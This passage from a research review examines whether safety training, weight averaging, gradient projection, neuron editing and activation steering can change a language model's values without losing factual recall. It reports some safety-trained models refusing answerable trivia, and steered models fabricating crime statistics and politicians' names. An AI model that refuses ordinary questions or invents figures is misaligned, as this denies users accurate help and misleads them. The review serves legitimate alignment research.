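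Mahmoud and colleagues then tried to separate the two behaviours. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the output of attention heads and kept the features tied to refusal, leaving out any that also tracked hallucination. While fine-tuning the model on commonsense questions, they removed from each update *g* the part that lay in the space of refusal features, $\mathcal{S}$:

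$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}(g)$$

If the refusal features lay along the first of two axes, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

Ordinary LoRA training slightly weakened refusal, while the protected training left it about as strong as before. The protected model was only slightly less accurate than the LoRA model, averaging 75.1% on seven tasks compared with 76.4%. The original model averaged 67.2%. On TruthfulQA, the protected model scored 36.5%, the LoRA model 33.2% and the original model 34.8%.

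So keeping features apart can reduce conflict between a value and other abilities. But this method protected a value while the model was trained on a task, whereas value steering requires protecting facts while the model is trained on a value. The TruthfulQA gain over the original model is also small, about 14 of the benchmark's 817 questions.

A model that refuses less doesn't necessarily have more factual knowledge, either. The paper's example of a truthful answer to a sensitive question is a steered model's list of crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests the model made them up.

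### Values that shift during other training

If facts and values depend on the same parts of a model, training it on something other than values should also disturb its values. The value drift in VISA looks like an example, as do two other findings, one about compassion for animals and one about politics. However, correlations in the training text could also explain those two findings.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on Dolly, a set of general questions and answers meant to make models helpful, and another on coding problems. The base model scored 60.2% on the 30 English questions of ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals. The copy fine-tuned on Dolly scored 35.7%, and the copy fine-tuned on coding problems scored 65.2%.

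Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness and compassion overlap inside the model, while coding occupies a largely separate part. They did not measure the model's internal activity, and their examples also fit a simpler explanation. When a farmer asked about wild horses damaging pasture, the helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing and quoted a price per head. The coding-trained model also listed culling, but added fertility control, relocation and the ethical difficulties. If the Dolly answers used for helpfulness training rarely raise ethical points, a model that imitates them will stop raising them, whether or not helpfulness and compassion share neurons.

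The helpfulness-trained model may also have become worse in general, as the researchers acknowledge. It scored 22% on ANIMA's control questions, compared with 56% for the base model and 78% for the coding-trained one. Results from a test of general moral reasoning are too inconsistent to show whether the model lost ability broadly. On the same 67 English questions, the gap between the two fine-tuned models was 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in another.

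The training text alone does not fully explain two further results. The fine-tuning data was all in English, yet the helpfulness-trained model also scored lower than the base model on questions in other languages (22.9% versus 38.6%). The model therefore learned something more general than English phrasing, though a habit of giving purely practical answers could also carry over between languages. Reinforcement learning lowered the English score to 15.4% with helpfulness data and to 30.3% with coding data. Coding data thus preserved compassion only under supervised fine-tuning, which does not fit well with the idea that compassion occupies a separate part of the model. However, the two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so the data may not explain the gap between them.

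Training on a third dataset, such as mathematics or summaries, would show whether helpfulness data reduces compassion unusually strongly or coding data has an unusually small effect. Rewriting Dolly's answers to include ethical considerations would test more directly how much the text itself matters. If the model stayed compassionate after training on the rewritten answers, shared parameters could not be the main cause of the original loss.

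In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each of four datasets, which covered science questions, Wikipedia facts, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

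Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content or writing style in the training data could explain the political lean. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. To test style, they trained a simple model that uses only short word sequences. It reproduced the pattern for the everyday facts, which other language models had written, but not for the other three datasets. The researchers leave the origin of the lean open.

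Shared parameters could explain why reward models trained on truth lean left, but two details support a different explanation, that the models had already learned the correlation from their pretraining text. First, the lean varied by topic. In the regression, the left-leaning statement received about 0.23 more reward on labour unions, while the right-leaning one received about 0.15 more on the death penalty. A single component that handled both truth and left-wing politics should not favour the right on some topics. Second, larger models usually leaned further left. If the overlap existed only because of limited capacity, it should shrink as models grow, as Young's theory of the alignment tax implies. Learned correlations could instead grow stronger, because a larger model can learn more of the associations in its text. Training reward models on a preference unrelated to truth would be a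 useful control, since it would show whether they lean left as well.

Changing a model's political stance can also make it state falsehoods. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) describes a partisan direction in the activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along it reversed the model's political stances and in some cases made it invent named politicians and organisations that suited the new stance. Steering did not change the weights, so the model had not lost any facts. Partisan writing contains many names, so a model steered to produce more of it may make some up.

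### The missing comparison

Research suggests that ordinary alignment training does not change where models store facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through further training, using pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While a model classified the false statement, they replaced its internal state at one layer and one token with the state from the true statement, and measured how far the output moved toward "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the fact affected the output.

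For Llama 3.1 8B, maps of where facts are stored before and after training correlated at 0.98 or higher in nearly every comparison. Internal states from the base model almost always worked in the trained model, but the reverse often failed, so training had added new representations while keeping the old ones usable. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed much the same, but the direction for refusal changed. A model can apparently learn to refuse without changing where it stores facts.

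The maps are too coarse to show whether facts and values depend on the same neurons. They record layers and word positions, and Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps. Two behaviours could compete for neurons within one layer without changing the map. The models also only had to recognise a true statement, which is easier than recalling a fact.

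The closest study to a direct comparison of facts and values is about culture. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that help models answer questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries. They multiplied each neuron's activity by the gradient of the answer's probability, which estimates how far that probability would fall without the neuron. They then excluded neurons that respond to the answer format or to country names.

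They switched off the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, and tested the models on two tasks. In the first, the models answered questions about other cultural facts, such as school and holidays. In the second, the researchers told the model that it was a person from a given country and had it predict that country's most common answers to the World Values Survey. Guessing would score 25 on the first task and about 50 on the second.

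| Model | Facts, intact | Facts, culture neurons off | Values, intact | Values, culture neurons off | Values, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 61.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 64.1 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
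| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 57.4 |

Factual scores fell sharply in every model. Value scores fell in four models, and the drop was statistically significant in three of them (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Llama). Llama also lost 25 points on a commonsense test, so its lower value score may reflect general damage to the model. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3, some neurons seem to serve both tasks.

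Yamamoto and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on two language tasks, updating only about 10% of its weights. Cultural scores fell when they updated the parts of the model with the most culture neurons. When they updated parts with none, the scores barely changed and the model still learned the new tasks. The two sets of parts came mostly from different layers, so layer depth could explain some of the difference.

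The main difficulty is that predicting a country's survey answers is itself a kind of factual knowledge. A historian can know what medieval monks valued without sharing those values. The study shows that neurons for some cultural facts also help with facts about people's values, but it gives little evidence about the values a model expresses as its own.

Other researchers have located neurons for a model's own values, but have compared them only with other behaviours or with each other. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) found that fewer than 0.4% of neurons relate to Schwartz's four broad groups of values. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) found a high overlap between neurons for justice and neurons for the rule of law. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* found that directions for warmth and for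 compliance with harmful requests overlapped less after fine-tuning in all four models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared neurons for a model's own Schwartz values with neurons for values that a prompt requests. One of its neurons for achievement responds to proper nouns and technical terms, which factual recall presumably needs as well, but a single neuron is only suggestive evidence that facts and values share neurons.

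No published study appears to have located the neurons for a Schwartz value and those for factual recall in the same model, then tested how each set affects both. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so if 0.4% of them mattered for a value and 1% for facts, two random sets of those sizes would share about 18 by chance. To show that the value and recall depend on the same neurons, researchers would have to find many more shared neurons than that, and switching them off would have to harm both more than switching off random neurons from the same layers. They could then train the value again with the shared neurons frozen and measure how many facts the model still recalled.

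## Can values be changed without losing facts?

If facts and values must compete, no method should be able to change a model's values and leave its factual recall intact. VISA's rewriter, the persona gate and Shi and colleagues' adaptive tone don't test this, because each keeps the value away from the step or question that needs the facts. Mahmoud and colleagues' separation of features doesn't test it either, because it protected a value, rather than facts, while the model learned a task. Four other methods do test it, because the new value and the old facts have to work in one model at the same time. They average weights, filter training updates, rescale chosen neurons or add a vector to the model's internal state.

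### Averaging the weights from before and after training

The simplest remedy is to undo part of the training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to be helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and then trained on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense scores improved at first and then fell.

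The researchers then mixed the weights from before this training, $\theta_0$, with those from after it, θ:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging a model's weights from before and after training, with α = 0.5, turns a weight that training raised from 0.50 to 0.60 into 0.55. Varying α from 0 to 1 gives a curve of reward against retained ability, with no further training. Lin and colleagues drew similar curves for early stopping, LoRA, and penalties on changes to the model's weights or predictions. All of these methods reduced forgetting but also lowered reward. At a given level of reward, averaging kept more ability than nearly all the others.

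The curvature calculation suggests why moving the weights partway back toward their original values can remove a larger share of the damage than of the reward gain. Near an optimum for the old abilities, damage grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so moving them halfway back removes three quarters of it. If reward grows in proportion to the distance, the model keeps half of its gain. When the weights are not near such an optimum and the gradient term dominates, moving halfway back removes only half of the damage.

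Lin and colleagues suggest instead that the two sets of weights may rely on different features for the same job, so an average that draws on both is less likely to fail. Averaging should help most in the early layers, where translation and polite conversation both need good representations of words. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, reward and the old abilities both improved, which could not happen if the trade-off were fixed.

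This result led to a layer-wise version, which gives each block of layers *k* its own ratio:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}^{[k]}=(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]}+\alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}$$

The search looks for the ratios that earn the most reward while keeping their mean at a chosen α. Three blocks worked best. With six or nine blocks, reward was higher but reading comprehension fell. In Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, the layer-wise average raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9.

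Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced forgetting without hurting alignment. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change from training. Either most of that change was unnecessary, or 0.2 refers to the share of the old weights.

These tests barely measure factual recall. Reading comprehension questions come with the passage that contains the answer, and the common-sense questions are multiple choice. A later study of safety training did measure recall, both for averaging and for a method applied during training.

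### Removing the conflicting part of each update

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, filter each training update before it reaches the weights. They take 200 general instructions and 200 factual questions with correct answers, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set. These two gradients show the directions in which the weights could move to make the model better or worse at such tasks. The researchers turn them into perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix *U*, and remove from the safety gradient *g* everything that lies along them:

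$$g'=g-UU^{\top}g$$

Suppose a model has two weights. The gradient of its general loss is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1, and the gradient of its safety loss is (1, −2). Their dot product is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the two goals conflict. Training moves against the gradient, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the ordinary step is (−0.1, 0.2). It lowers the safety loss by about 0.5 and raises the general loss by about 0.1. Projection changes the safety gradient to

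$$(1,-2)-(-1)\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(1.6,\,-1.2)$$

The step becomes (−0.16, 0.12). The general loss no longer changes, and the safety loss still falls by 0.4.

This protection is only approximate because it does not prevent damage from curvature. The projection also removes the overlap when the two goals agree, so the model loses any improvement in general ability that safety training would have brought.

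Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety prompts, using refusals written by GPT-4o-mini as the answers the models should imitate or prefer. They measured recall with SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers and no multiple-choice options. StrongReject measures how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, and a higher score is safer. All scores in the table are percentages.

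| Training | Qwen: SimpleQA | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: StrongReject | Llama: SimpleQA | Llama: MMLU | Llama: StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 73.50 | 44.83 | 1.90 | 71.07 | 56.59 |
| SFT | 0.79 | 72.00 | 90.48 | 0.72 | 70.00 | 97.27 |
| SFT, then averaging | 2.24 | 72.64 | 66.65 | 1.43 | 70.64 | 77.34 |
| SFT with LoRA | 0.67 | 71.50 | 95.54 | 0.42 | 69.07 | 96.62 |
| SFT with general examples mixed in | 3.47 | 69.93 | 70.38 | 3.54 | 67.43 | 71.38 |
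| SFT with projection | 3.61 | 73.21 | 87.37 | 2.88 | 70.93 | 94.81 |

Ordinary safety training reduced Qwen's correct answers on SimpleQA by three quarters but lowered its MMLU score by only 1.5 points. MMLU alone would have suggested that the model's knowledge was almost unchanged. Mixing in general examples raised SimpleQA recall above its original level, while MMLU fell by more than 3 points in both models.

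Averaging recovered a little over half of the lost recall but removed about half of the safety gain. Projection did much better, keeping about 93% of the safety gain on StrongReject and restoring recall to at least its original level in both models. The trade-off was worse for Llama trained with DPO. Projection raised its SimpleQA score from 0.25% to 3.05% but lowered its StrongReject score from 97.7% to 85.9%.

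Projection blocked movement in two directions, estimated from 400 examples. Two directions cannot describe the thousands of separate facts that SimpleQA tests, so if safety training had erased those facts one by one, projection should have saved few of them. The loss more plausibly came from a shift that affected many answers at once, as in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

Sun and colleagues' other runs support this interpretation. Qwen scored 3.70% on SimpleQA after projection with only the factual examples, and 1.16% after projection with only the general instructions. Projection with 200 school mathematics problems gave 3.44%, although such problems contain almost no facts about the world. Like factual questions, they call for one definite answer, so the projection may have preserved the model's tendency to commit to an answer.

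The training data contains refusals, so a model may learn to decline difficult trivia too. The clearest sign is a Llama model trained with SFT and then DPO with LoRA, which scored 99.9% on StrongReject but 0.07% on SimpleQA. It scored 10.3% on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to choose an option. Sun and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that safety and usable recall can coexist, but weaker evidence about values that don't involve refusing, such as tradition or benevolence.

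The protected directions also have to be recomputed as the model changes during training. Computing them only once gave a SimpleQA score of 1.02% after SFT, compared with 3.61% when they were recomputed every 30 steps. Recomputing them increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though training with general examples mixed in took over 4 hours.

Sun and colleagues did not report error bars. Qwen's apparent gain over its original score, from 3.33% to 3.61%, is about 12 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and could easily be chance. The drop after ordinary training, about 110 questions, is much less likely to be chance. Sun and colleagues describe conflicting gradients as one of several causes of the alignment tax.

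### Editing the neurons for one value

NeVA changes a model's values while it runs, without training the model itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. They look for the neurons behind each of the ten Schwartz values in three steps.

1. For each layer, they train a simple classifier to tell text that expresses the value from text that does not. The classifier yields a direction in the model's internal state, and they keep only layers where it is at least 95% accurate.
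2. They compare this direction with what each feed-forward neuron adds to the internal state. The similarity *s* is positive if the neuron pushes toward the value and negative if it pushes away from it.
3. They pick the neurons with the strongest similarity in either direction, usually 3% of those in the middle layers, and rescale their activity *a* as the model writes:

$$a'=a\,\big(1+\beta\,\operatorname{sign}(a)\,\operatorname{sign}(s)\big)$$

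With β = 0.9, a neuron's activity of 2 rises to 3.8 if the neuron pushes toward the value and drops to 0.2 if it pushes away.

Yang and colleagues compared NeVA with SFT and with two kinds of activation steering. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the average difference between the model's internal states for examples with and without the value. ConVA adds the classifier's direction instead and adjusts the strength for each prompt. The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten values.

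| Model | No steering | SFT | CAA | ConVA | NeVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.2 | 47.2 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 70.2 | 65.7 | 72.3 | 72.8 |

The methods targeted the same ten values, yet their effects on Qwen's MMLU score ranged from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 0.2. The meaning of a value therefore can't determine the loss on this test. The largest loss came from CAA, which doesn't change the model's weights and so can't have erased any facts. Yang and colleagues used CAA at its highest strength for seven of the ten values in Qwen but only two in Llama-3-8B, which may explain why it did much more harm to Qwen.

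All three models lost between 2.0 and 2.7 points after SFT. However, the SFT ran for ten passes through the data at ten times the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, so gentler training might have caused a smaller drop.

NeVA's main advantage over ConVA is that it changes values more for a similar loss of factual knowledge. Llama-3-8B scored 64.1% on MMLU with either method. When the target value was achievement, the share of answers favouring it rose from 6% to 28% with ConVA and to 52% with NeVA. Editing the same number of random neurons barely changed the model's values, so the effect depends on which neurons are edited. The researchers measured only how the random edits affected values, so the results do not show whether value neurons matter unusually much for facts.

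NeVA also had less effect than ConVA on values it wasn't targeting. If steering toward achievement raises power by 10 points, and steering toward power raises it by 40, the leakage is 10/40 = 0.25. Averaged over all 90 pairs of values, leakage was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA, about 40% lower. Both methods lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by the same amount, so reducing interference between values did not by itself protect knowledge.

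Part of the measured value change may be a loss of balance in the answers. The questions were dilemmas, such as whether David should help a friend move if it means missing a weekend away with his partner. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers and was instructed not to count any that weighed both sides. The edited model began its reply with "Of course!" and moved on to packing tips, while the other versions discussed David's options. A one-sided reply can also omit relevant facts, and neither MMLU nor the study's fluency test, which covers only grammar, would detect the omission.

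### Steering strength and its cost

All of these methods have a strength setting, whether it is α, β or the length of a vector. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put several of them into one formula. If *h* is the input to a layer with weights *W* and bias *b*, its output after steering is

$$h'=(W+m\,\Delta W)\,h+(b+m\,\Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning and LoRA change the weights by $\Delta W$, and activation steering adds a vector, $\Delta b$. The strength *m* scales both. For instance, multiplying a LoRA correction by 0.5 gives the average of the weights from before and after training.

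To measure the effects of strength, the researchers wrote two answers to each question, one for each side of a trait such as power-seeking. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}$$

Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the two answers from 6% and 2% to 3.5% and 0.5%. The first answer is now seven times as likely as the second, up from three times, so preference has risen. Their combined probability has dropped from 8% to 4%, so utility has fallen.

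In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly at low steering strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering became stronger in either direction. The curves had much the same shape for vectors, LoRA and direct changes to the weights.

Xu and colleagues explain this by the region of internal states that a model visits in normal use. Later layers learned to interpret states in that region, and a strong push takes the state outside it. They describe how well the later layers still cope with a factor that shrinks as *m* moves away from its best value $m_0$:

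$$D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Utility depends only on *D*. Preference depends on *D* multiplied by a term that grows with *m*, because steering pushes directly toward the trait. With $m_0=0$, *L* = 4 and *p* = 1, *D* is 0.8 at a steering strength of *m* = 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. The product *m* × *D*, a simple stand-in for the gain in preference, is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 increases the preference gain by a quarter but cuts *D* by more than a third. Doubling it again to 4 lowers both.

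The fitted curves explained over 95% of the variation in most settings. But the formula has separate values of $m_0$, *L* and *p* for positive and negative strengths, which makes it flexible enough to fit many smooth curves. The close fit is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for its cause.

Utility here also differs from factual recall. A steered model loses utility without losing a fact when it gives a correct answer in its own words that differs from both prepared answers. If the explanation is right, though, it gives the fourth view a mechanism. Strong steering would leave the facts in the weights but move the internal state to where later layers can't use those facts well.

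Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training objective called SPLIT, which keeps both prepared answers likely while widening the gap between them. On a test that scored concept expression, instruction following and fluency together from 0 to 2, SPLIT raised Qwen's best LoRA score from 1.40 to 1.64. It scored slightly lower than an existing method in two of the six comparisons.

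### Cultural values and general knowledge

A test of broader values had a less encouraging result. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to move three small models toward the typical values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They used a prompt describing a person from the country, a steering vector, or both. They measured values on two scales, traditional versus secular-rational and survival versus self-expression, with dilemmas such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones.

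They then tested the models on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four countries. In the combined method, the researchers computed the vector with the country prompt in place.

| Steering | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 73.4 | 60.8 |
| Detailed country prompt | 59.8 | 71.9 | 56.2 |
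| Vector | 56.1 | 70.7 | 56.4 |
| Prompt and vector | 56.7 | 70.4 | 53.0 |

Gemma, the easiest of the three models to steer, lost 7.8 points, while Llama, whose values hardly changed, lost 1.8. A score based on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Llama's loss could be chance, but Gemma's almost certainly is not. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a method shouldn't be credited with preserving knowledge if it barely changed the model's values.

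Some of Gemma's errors may be answers that fit the person it was asked to play. A third of the questions were classed as culturally sensitive, and a model playing a person from Vietnam might reasonably answer some of them differently. Separate scores for the culturally neutral questions would show how much of the loss this explains.

The two value scales were also hard to separate. When Dang and colleagues used a vector to move a model along one scale, the model moved 72–81% as far along the other. Countries show a similar link, with a correlation of 0.47 between the two scales in survey data. The models may have learned this link from human writing. If so, removing it with better steering would make the models less realistic.

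### Comparing the methods at equal value change

The next table sets the methods side by side. The changes in MMLU are in percentage points, and Gemma's is for Global-MMLU.

| Method and model | Change in values | Change in MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, Qwen2.5-7B | Safety from 45 to 67 | −0.9 | 3.3% to 2.2% |
| Projection, Qwen2.5-7B | Safety from 45 to 87 | −0.3 | 3.3% to 3.6% |
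| ConVA, Llama-3-8B | Achievement from 6% to 28% | −1.6 | Not measured |
| NeVA, Llama-3-8B | Achievement from 6% to 52% | −1.6 | Not measured |
| Prompt and vector, Gemma-3-4B | Largest cultural shift of three models | −7.8 | Not measured |

Projection beats averaging on every measure here, and NeVA beats ConVA. Comparisons across the two pairs mean little, because 22 points of safety and 22 points of achievement are not equivalent. To rank the methods fairly, researchers would need to apply each one to the same value in the same model at several strengths, and plot recall against the change in the value, as Lin and colleagues did with reward. Yang and colleagues varied NeVA's strength for achievement, but recorded only value expression and fluency at each setting.

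The larger gap in the evidence is recall, because only the safety experiments asked questions without answer options. NeVA caused only a small loss on MMLU, but it could have caused a much larger loss of recall, as safety training did in Qwen. Testing Yang and colleagues' edited models on SimpleQA would show whether it did, and would take only an afternoon.

The models are also small, none larger than 13 billion parameters. If the overlap between facts and values is incidental, in Young's sense, the loss should shrink as models grow. Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters are mixed. Ordinary DPO reduced the models' SimpleQA scores by 100%, 75% and 53%, respectively, as predicted. Ordinary SFT reduced them by 87%, 75% and 76%, so the loss did not shrink between 3 and 7 billion parameters.
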